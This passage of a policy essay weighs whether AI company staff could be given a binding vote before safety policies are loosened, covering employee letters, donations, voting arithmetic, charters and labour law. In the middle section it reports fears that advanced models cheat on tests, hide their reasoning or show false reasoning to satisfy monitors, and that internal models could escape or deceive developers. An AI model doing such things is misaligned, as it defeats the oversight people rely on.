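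Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, both signed the letter in July, five months after they had supported dropping the company's unilateral promise. The two positions are consistent, because the signatories wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and Anthropic made the same argument in February. An employee could sign the letter and also vote to drop the promise for that reason.

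Some of the 76 personal comments attached to the letter hint at differences on this point. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that no single actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Both are clearly worried, but their comments don't show how either would vote if management proposed relaxing a safeguard because a competitor had done so.

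Still, there are very few industries where a thousand employees would ask for help in slowing down their own product. The letter makes it unlikely that AI staff as a whole dismiss the danger, and it suggests that many would welcome restraint if it applied to everyone.

### Donations and anonymous interviews

Political donations are a better test of conviction than a signature, because they cost money. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) examined donations before a congressional primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, supported the right of states to pass AI safety laws, and OpenAI's president, Brockman, opposed him. The company's top-donating employees nevertheless gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups that backed him. At Anthropic, staff and executives were on the same side.

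The OpenAI donations are stronger evidence than the Anthropic ones because the donors were going against their own president. But the total mostly reflects the views of the largest donors. Ten employees giving $30,000 each would produce $300,000, which wouldn't show what the thousands who gave nothing think. American law also bars foreign nationals without permanent residence from donating, which excludes many people who work in AI. And a law would bind OpenAI's competitors too, so employees who support one might not support restraint by OpenAI alone.

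In November 2026, Axios published reporting that bears more directly on the decisions a safety policy governs. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

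They reasoned that training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, and that more capable models get better at passing them by cheating. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced models now show less of that reasoning or produce a false version that satisfies the monitors.

Several employees also told Mills that their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, and researchers feared the executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

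Here, unlike in July, people were criticising their own employers over models the companies had already built, which is closer to what staff would be voting on. However, two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies, and some of the people Mills quotes worked at neither. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who are content. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The union ballot at DeepMind had a similar weakness because it left out non-members.

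Opposing a release is also not always cautious. One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only limited access to them. But an internal model can still escape, deceive its developers or speed up AI research, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some employees might vote against releasing a model and then for looser rules on using it in their own work, so a single scale from release to caution would misclassify them.

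### Three kinds of employee

Most of this evidence comes from researchers, and much of it from the minority who work on safety. A staff vote would include everyone, so it helps to consider three groups separately.

Safety staff are the best documented group and the most cautious. They include Evan Hubinger, who endorsed Coxon's warning while still at Anthropic, and several of the people who resigned in 2026. But they would not all vote the same way. Campbell signed the 2023 letter because she thought the alternative was worse for safety, and a safety researcher today might accept a looser policy to keep a careful company at the frontier.

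The votes of other researchers and engineers are harder to predict. Some of the most senior signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They also want people to use what they have built, and many believe that AI will cure diseases and make the world richer. Early employees in this group probably hold some of the largest stakes.

There is hardly any evidence about how sales, marketing, finance and support staff would vote. They may lean toward release, because their work depends on having new products to sell and they see less of the testing that alarms researchers. But many of them probably joined recently and own less stock, so they may have less to gain from a release, and salespeople who have to answer worried customers after an accident may value a strict policy.

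Suppose a company's management wants to loosen its safety policy and needs a majority of staff to agree. The invented figures below illustrate how much the vote's outcome depends on the group outsiders know least about.

| Group | Share of staff | Share of the group voting no | Share of all staff voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Other researchers and engineers | 40% | 50% | 20% |
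| Commercial and other staff | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| All staff | 100% | – | 43% |

With 43% against, the loosening passes. It would still pass if every member of the safety staff voted no, because opposition would rise only to 45%. But if the share of commercial staff voting no rose from 30% to 45%, total opposition would reach 50.5% and block the change. Safety researchers probably could not win such a vote alone, so they would have to persuade colleagues in other departments.

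The median employee at Anthropic probably has around $10 million in company stock, arrived after 2024 and does not work on safety. Anything further is a guess, but most AI staff would probably support a slowdown that applied to every leading company. Most would probably also accept a looser policy if managers they trusted said it was necessary to keep up, though this is far from certain. They would be harder to persuade soon after a serious accident, or if the change looked like a way to meet a quarterly sales target. This evidence is too weak to show whether the workforce is at 45 or 65 on the scale used earlier.

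A confidential poll of randomly chosen employees could give much better evidence than any of the sources above. The question would have to be about a definite choice, such as whether Anthropic should have kept its promise to wait for adequate safeguards even if competitors did not. An outside body would need to run the poll so that employees didn't have to worry about who might see their answers. It should record each person's department, length of service and approximate equity. Comparing colleagues in similar jobs with large and small holdings would give some idea of how much money affects their views. At a company of 5,300 people, a random sample of 400 would give the share opposed to within about five percentage points.

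## How a staff consent rule could be written

Nobody knows how employees at AI companies would vote on a weaker safety policy, so the drafters of a staff consent rule can't count on them to be cautious. How the rule is written could also decide the result, because one version would block a change that another would let through, even if the same employees held the same opinions.

### Who votes

In the earlier example of a company-wide vote, 43% of staff opposed a loosening, so it passed. If only the safety staff and the other researchers and engineers had voted, 56% would have opposed it and it would have failed.

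If a rule can leave out the sales department to get a more cautious result, management could later use the same freedom to leave out other staff. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of recommendations on governing AI companies, favours including as many kinds of worker as possible, from elite engineers to support staff. It also warns that employees often lack the information they need, and that they cannot be relied on to serve the public when a small elite among them stands to make a great deal of money.

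Some people doubt that even the technical staff would help. In the forum thread *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, one commenter says, based on a few conversations, that employees of the major laboratories seem less worried about safety than their managers. Another replies that workers without stock options should be more careful than management, because they share the danger of a reckless release but little of the profit. Most employees of AI companies have stock options, but many of the contractors who label data and moderate content do not. Giving these contractors a vote would add people with no shares to protect. But they know little about the models, and management can decline to renew their contracts.

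In *Lifting Labor's Voice*, Strine, Kovvali and Williams (2022) consider similar questions for American companies whose workers might one day elect directors. They suspect that the politicians who support the idea want only workers based in the United States to vote. At Google, that would exclude DeepMind's staff in London. They also mention that a repressive government could pressure employees living under it, though they don't want to overstate this risk. Their most useful warning for a safety policy is that a company could gerrymander the electorate by reclassifying employees as contractors or outsourcing their work to smaller firms.

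### What needs consent, and who decides

If the rule covers only changes that loosen the policy, so that staff can't block a tightening, somebody has to decide which changes count as loosening. Management will be inclined to call a change a clarification or a minor revision, as Anthropic did when it narrowed one of its security standards in 2025.

One workable rule would require staff consent to the whole new policy if any clause permits something the old policy forbade or delayed, even if other clauses are stricter. Management could still add popular measures to win votes, but adding them would not avoid the vote. Since this rule would also catch trivial changes, an outside body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could exempt those it considers minor. If management failed to put a change to a vote, perhaps 5% of staff could petition the same body to decide whether one was needed.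 The old policy should stay in force until that body decides, so that management does not gain from delay.

A company can also loosen its policy in practice without touching its main promises. Redefining a danger threshold, as Anthropic did in July 2026, can have this effect. Staff could hardly vote on every measurement without running the company, but they could vote on what the company has to measure. The rule would therefore need to require consent for several other decisions:

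- redefining a danger threshold so that models are less likely to reach it
- moving work covered by the policy to a subsidiary or partner that the policy does not bind
- abolishing the policy or letting it expire
- changing the consent rule itself.

Each addition gives staff more to vote on, and people stop reading the documents when they have to vote too often. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect in 2026. The company could save up its proposals and hold one vote every six months.

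### A vote of 100 employees

A higher threshold makes staff consent harder to get, so it gives more power to whoever opposes a change. Suppose the safety policy scores 70 on the scale from 0 to 100 used earlier, and management proposes lowering it to 60. Of the company's 100 employees, 20 have an ideal score of 80, 25 have an ideal of 68, and 55 have an ideal of 50.

The midpoint between 60 and 70 is 65, so everyone with an ideal below 65 votes for the proposal. That gives it 55%, which is enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds.

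Management can still change the policy under the two-thirds rule, but it needs 67 votes, so it has to win over some of the people who prefer a level of 68. They will accept anything from 66 to 70, and a proposal of 66 would pass with 80% of the vote. Under a simple majority, management needs only the people who prefer 50, and they would accept anything down to 30. The board would then be the only check on how far the policy could fall.

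The rule also has to specify whether approval requires two thirds of the votes cast or two thirds of all employees. If 60 of 100 employees vote, two thirds of the votes cast is 40 people. Two thirds of all employees is 67, which 60 voters can't reach even if they all agree. The Volkswagen law counts every member of the company's supervisory board, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. That is reasonable for a board of 20 people whose job is to attend. In a company of thousands, it could keep the old policy in place just because many employees didn't bother to vote, and management would have a good argument for scrapping the rule.

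### When the voters change

If the 20 strictest employees leave and the company replaces them with people whose ideal is 50, the same proposal of 60 wins 75% of the vote and passes under either threshold. Whoever controls hiring and dismissal can therefore change the result without anyone changing their mind.

Management wouldn't have to replace all 20, because swapping 12 opponents for supporters would give it the 67 votes it needs. It could also get there without any departures by hiring 35 more supporters, since 90 votes out of 135 is exactly two thirds. A company that grows quickly and hires to meet sales targets will change its electorate even if no one plans it.

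A company could try to prevent this by making new employees wait a year before they vote, by letting people who leave keep their vote for a year, or by doing both. In the example, these rules would have the following effects:

| Who votes after the replacement | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All current staff | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Current staff except new arrivals | 55 | 25 | 69% |
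| Current staff and recent leavers | 75 | 45 | 62.5% |
| Recent leavers, and current staff except new arrivals | 55 | 45 | 55% |

A waiting period for new staff does not help much alone, because the opponents have still left. Letting former staff vote is enough to block the proposal under the two-thirds rule. Doing both restores the original electorate, and a company could do this by giving a vote to everyone it employed a year before the proposal. Companies already use a similar device, the record date, to decide which shareholders may vote at a meeting.

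Letting former employees vote has drawbacks. Safety researchers often move to a competitor, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, and a competitor's employee has a selfish reason to keep a rival's policy strict. The rule could exclude anyone who has joined another AI developer, but then management would benefit whenever a rival hired its critics. Former employees also lose access to confidential evidence.

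Protected representatives are another remedy. Suppose the 100 employees elect a council of 20 in proportion to their views, so that 11 members favour the change and 9 oppose it. The members serve for three years, and the company can't dismiss them without the approval of the council or a court, as with German works councils. If the strictest employees leave, the members they elected stay, and the proposal still falls short of the 14 votes it needs. But at the next election, the new workforce would choose 15 members in favour and 5 against. The council gives staff time to notice that the workforce is changing, but doesn't prevent it.

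All these remedies protect votes, not jobs, so fear of dismissal may still keep employees from opposing management openly.

### The ballot and what voters know

Employees should vote by secret ballot. Strine and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit the ballot without the employer learning how anyone voted. They suggest hiring the firms that already count votes at shareholder meetings, and having outside observers attend some elections until companies gain experience. A secret ballot would have spared OpenAI's employees the pressure they faced in 2023, when colleagues could see who had signed a letter.

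A secret ballot protects staff less in a small group. If a safety team of 30 votes unanimously against a change, management knows how each member voted. Publishing whether the change passed, but not the count, would help.

Elected representatives raise the opposite problem, because the people who chose them need to know how they voted. Otherwise a representative could promise caution during the campaign and then approve every proposal to loosen the safety policy.

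Voters also need a fair account of the proposal. Management could send them the new text with every change marked and explain its reasons, and opponents could have the same space to reply. Strine and colleagues suggest a similar process for board elections, in which the company would distribute all candidates' material even-handedly and each candidate might get 15 uninterrupted minutes in an online forum. Two weeks would probably be enough for people to read a safety policy and argue about it.

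The evidence for or against a policy change is harder to share with staff than the text of the change, because it may include details of a dangerous capability or a security weakness. Anthropic guarantees only 200 people access to its unredacted risk reports. Staff could elect a few colleagues with clearance to read the full evidence and write a summary for everyone else, and an outside evaluator could check that the summary is accurate. Voters would have to trust these colleagues, but most already have to trust management's redactions.

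A ballot would also be difficult for a listed company, because news that it plans to release a model sooner could move the share price, and employees cannot legally trade on that news before it is public. The company would have to stop thousands of people from selling shares during the ballot or announce the proposal publicly on the first day. A public announcement seems better, and it would also give regulators and customers the advance notice that Anthropic's rules do not guarantee them.

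### Can a divided workforce decide?

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann has made the best-known argument against giving employees control of companies. In *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, Hansmann (1998) argues that employee control works well when the employees in control have very similar interests, which is uncommon. A law firm's partners do much the same work and often share the profits by a simple rule, so they have relatively little to fight about. Pilots and baggage handlers, by contrast, want different things from an airline. Investors may disagree about many things, but nearly all want their shares to be worth more.

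Divided voters can make worse decisions as well as slower ones. A majority that gains a little from a decision can outvote a minority that loses a lot. Voting can also fail to settle on a policy. Suppose a company is choosing between a strict policy, a loose policy and a compromise. One third of staff rank them strict, compromise, loose. Another third rank them compromise, loose, strict, and the rest rank them loose, strict, compromise. Whichever policy the company has, a majority wants to replace it, because two thirds prefer strict to the compromise, two thirds prefer the compromise to loose, and two thirds prefer loose to strict.

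The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always avoid this sort of problem while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Some scholars of company law use his theorem to argue that only shareholders should vote. Hayden and Bodie (2009), in *Arrow's Theorem and the Exclusive Shareholder Franchise*, reply that these scholars greatly overestimate how much more often votes would go in circles if more groups took part. They add that even a circular vote would almost certainly not lead the company to make inconsistent decisions. In a later book chapter, *The Argument from Arrow's Theorem*, they also dispute the claim that shareholders all want the same thing.

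Hansmann's argument is much stronger against a workforce that runs a company than against one that can only refuse a particular kind of change. A company makes many decisions every week, and a deadlock over prices or hiring would soon damage it. Under a staff consent rule, management still makes those decisions, and a deadlock over safety policy leaves the old policy in force. Each ballot also offers only two options, and majority preferences can cycle only among three or more. Management could exploit a cycle over several ballots by choosing the order of its proposals, but every step that loosened the policy would need staff consent.

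His point about divided interests still applies to what staff might ask for in return. Salespeople, researchers and safety staff would want different concessions, and management could win votes by satisfying whichever group asked for the least. A two-thirds rule would require management to concede more.

### Putting the rule into a company's charter

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law allows a staff consent rule. A company's charter can create a class of shares and require the holders of those shares to approve any action the charter names. Anthropic already has a class of employee shares whose holders vote on a few listed matters, so it could add loosening its safety policy to the list.

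Votes normally follow shares, which would be a problem for a staff consent rule. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021, and according to the Collective Intelligence Project, they will probably come to control the board over time. But the employees with the most stock have the most votes, and also the most to lose from a delayed release. A company could instead give each employee a single share that pays nothing, or a trust could hold one share and be required to vote it as the staff ballot directs.

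Management can't easily remove such a right once it is in the charter. Changing a charter requires board and shareholder approval, and Delaware law gives a class of shareholders its own vote on most amendments that would damage its special rights. A merger can eliminate a class of shares, so the right has to be written into the charter in a way that covers mergers too. Since 2024, Delaware companies have also been able to grant shareholders approval rights by contract. A contract is quicker to arrange, but a court might award damages for a breach instead of restoring the old policy.

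Getting a staff consent rule into the charter would be difficult. At Anthropic, the rule would probably need the support of the co-founders, who hold a narrow majority of the general votes.

United Airlines shows that a large American company can give its workers a veto. In 1994 its employees accepted pay cuts and other concessions in exchange for 55% of the stock, according to *United Airlines* from CLEO, a library on employee ownership at Rutgers University. They also got three board seats and a veto over some strategic decisions, according to *United's Bankruptcy Flirtation and Employee Ownership* from NCEO, an American non-profit that studies employee-owned companies.

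United's unions wanted to stop the company from splitting into regional carriers, expanding into other businesses and outsourcing their members' work. NCEO's *United Airlines, ESOPs, and Employee Ownership* reports that they succeeded, but that neither they nor management had much interest in employee ownership after that. The veto served the people who held it, much as Volkswagen's has. United's bankruptcy in 2002 is weak evidence about the veto, because the attacks of September 2001 had badly hurt the whole industry.

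### What directors owe, and to whom

Staff could elect directors instead of voting on each change. These directors would have the same legal duties as other directors and could not simply vote as staff wished. At an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors may help employees or the public only if the decision has some rational connection to the shareholders' interests. This test is easy to meet, and a staff-elected director at Alphabet could argue that a catastrophe would ruin the company. But refusing a release would be harder to defend if the danger fell almost entirely on outsiders.

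Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of everyone the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Strine and colleagues think this form suits worker directors better, because all directors then have the same broad duty, whoever elected them.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many Anthropic employees may be rich enough to qualify on their own, provided they own shares and not just options. They would still struggle to overturn a loosening of the safety policy in court. The law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

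Employees who vote as shareholders have more freedom than directors because they can generally vote in their own interest. A court would not examine whether they rejected a change out of concern for humanity or approved it to protect the value of their stock.

### The labour law problem

American labour law makes it risky for a company to create a body that speaks for its workers. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate, interfere with or financially support a labour organisation. Congress passed the Act in 1935, when many companies set up unions they controlled to keep independent ones out. The Act defines a labour organisation broadly, as any body that employees take part in and that exists at least partly to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions.

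In 1989 Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer of electrical components, set up committees on subjects such as absenteeism, smoking and pay after its workers complained. Management chose the subjects and paid the members for their time. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the committees were labour organisations dominated by the company, which the Act forbids. A federal appeals court agreed two years later. Strine and colleagues cite Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the labour board, who concluded that European-style works councils would break the same rule and that companies would need permission from Congress to try them.

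A staff consent rule could probably avoid the ban if it were limited to questions such as whether to release a dangerous model, which don't concern pay, hours or working conditions. A direct ballot is also safer than a council because it creates no standing body to negotiate with management. A council that makes decisions may be legally safer than one that only advises. In a 2001 case about committees at a can factory in Texas, the labor board held that they were not "dealing with" management because the company had delegated actual decisions to them.

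The danger would grow if representatives began trading their consent for better pay, because they would then be bargaining through a body that the company had created and probably funded. Section 8(a)(2) would therefore have the useful side effect of discouraging deals like those Volkswagen's workers made.

The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment in tasks such as hiring, disciplining or directing others. Courts have excluded managerial employees too, meaning those who form and carry out company policy. A senior researcher who leads a small team might be a supervisor, and the head of a safety team who drafts the safety policy might be managerial. A rule in the company's charter could let these people vote, but the Act would not protect them if the company punished them for campaigning.

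A binding vote could even take this protection away from other employees. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that professors at Yeshiva University were managerial employees because they effectively decided what the university taught, to whom and how. A lawyer for an AI company could argue that researchers who control its safety policy are managerial too. The argument looks weak if the researchers control only one kind of decision, but nobody has tested it.

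A union would not solve the problem. Employers have to bargain over pay, hours and other terms of employment, but core decisions about what a company makes belong to management. The Roosevelt Institute (2020), an American think tank, calls this area the "zone of entrepreneurial control". A willing employer may discuss other subjects, so the Institute slightly overstates the limit when it says that unions cannot bargain over anything outside employment terms. But a union can't lawfully strike to force an agreement on those subjects, so a safety policy would probably be negotiated only if management wanted it to be. Parts of the policy that affect staff directly, such as security monitoring or protection for people who raise concerns, have a better claim to count as working conditions.

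### Bills in Congress and plans for AI companies

Two Senate bills from 2018 would have put workers on American boards. Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act would have required companies listed on a stock exchange to let employees choose at least a third of their directors, with one vote per employee. Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would have set the share at two fifths for every corporation with annual receipts above $1 billion, listed or not, and given all directors duties like those of directors at a public benefit corporation. Neither bill became law.

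Both bills would have left workers in the minority, so other directors could still have outvoted them on a safety policy. A Delaware company's charter can require a two-thirds board vote to loosen the policy, which could let worker directors block the change if they had enough seats. On a board of nine, for example, they would need four votes to block it. Warren's bill would give employees four seats, but the Reward Work Act would give them only three.

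Strine and colleagues support the aim of these bills but think board seats alone would achieve little in the United States, because American workers lack the works councils and strong unions that inform and support worker directors in Germany. They propose several reforms to go with the seats:

- Large companies would have to adopt the duties of a public benefit corporation, under state law.
- They would disclose more about how they treat workers, the environment and society.
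- The board committee that sets executives' pay would become a workforce committee responsible for the whole staff, with at least one worker director.
- That committee could experiment with works councils if Congress allowed it.
- Congress would strengthen unions and let them bargain for whole industries.

Their workforce committee would oversee pay, discrimination and safety at work, but not the danger a model poses to the public. An AI company could still borrow the design by putting staff-elected directors on the committee that reviews its safety policy. Some on the right also support giving workers more say in how companies are run. *A proposal for improving labor-management relations in the workplace*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, recommends new legal channels for workers to speak collectively at work and in corporate governance.

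Few proposals deal specifically with AI companies. *Shared Code* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could give worker-run committees more say over decisions that management usually makes. It also describes a trust that would own a company and include employees on its board, and a "golden share" that would let an outside organisation block specific violations of the company's mission. A golden share that could block a loosening of safety policy would work much like a staff veto, but the people deciding would have no stock to protect.

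*Towards a Right to Shape AI*, by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, gives a more exact voting rule. The committee, which the Spanish government set up, wants works councils to be able to veto AI systems that employers introduce. At the European level, the board and the works council would each have to approve a system by majority vote, and the company would pay for an AI expert to advise the council. The proposal is about the AI that companies use on their own staff, but the double majority would suit a safety policy well because it adds the workers' consent to the board's without replacing it.

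One commenter in the forum thread on unions suggests an organisation of machine learning workers from every company, modelled on the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It would have no veto, but it could press all the companies to act at the same time, so that no workforce had to hold back its own employer while competitors continued. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) similarly treats some AI workers as geopolitical actors, because states often have reasons to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them. If so, legislators may be slow to require staff consent, and the first company to adopt such a rule would have to do so voluntarily.

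### Three versions compared

The example of 100 employees can show how different versions of the rule would work. Suppose the 20 strictest employees are the safety staff, the board has seven members, and management again wants to lower the policy from 70 to 60. Staff elect three of the directors in proportion to staff views, so two have an ideal policy of 50 and one has an ideal policy of 68. The other four directors support the proposal.

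| | All-staff ballot | Safety-staff veto | Elected directors with a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent needed | Two thirds of votes cast by people employed a year earlier | A majority of current safety staff | Five of seven directors |
| Proposal of 60 | Fails with 55% | Fails with no support | Passes by 6 to 1 |
| Same proposal after the safety staff are replaced by people at 50 | Fails with 55% | Passes unanimously | Passes by 6 to 1 |
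| Time needed | Weeks | Days | Hours |
| Keeping evidence secret | Hard | Fairly easy | Easiest |
| Simplest way to capture it | Hire people who favour release, and wait a year | Replace or reorganise the team | Win over one elected director |

A veto held by safety staff gives the strongest protection unless management tries to weaken it, which is easier when there are few voters. Replacing a tenth of the voters means replacing 5 people in a team of 50, or 500 in a company of 5,000. OpenAI broke up Leike's team in 2024 and fired three safety researchers in 2026, whatever its reasons. Management could also move product engineers into the safety team until they outnumbered the existing members. This version would therefore need votes for recent leavers more than other versions would. It would also need an outside body to decide who counts as safety staff.

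Elected directors do badly in the example because a two-thirds rule on the board doesn't protect a minority of the staff. Most employees want a looser policy, so most of the directors they elect do too. Even with a cautious workforce, all three elected directors would have to oppose a looser policy to block it, since management needs only one of their votes to reach five. If the rule also required a majority of the elected directors, management would need two. One advantage of elected directors over a ballot is that they can propose a tighter policy themselves.

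The delay from seeking consent is a limited problem, because a company could still tighten its policy at once. But it might sometimes have good reason to loosen the policy quickly. For example, if criminals were exploiting a flaw in hospital software, the fastest way to find a fix might be to use a model that the company has promised not to deploy yet. An all-staff ballot would take too long. The rule could let management waive the consent requirement for 14 days and renew the waiver only with consent. It could also forbid irreversible steps under the waiver, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to copy.

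A company could also combine the versions. Elected directors, who can see the secret evidence and meet the same day, could decide whether to grant the waiver. The whole staff could then vote on whether to make it permanent. If they voted no or the ballot came too late, the old policy would return on the fifteenth day.
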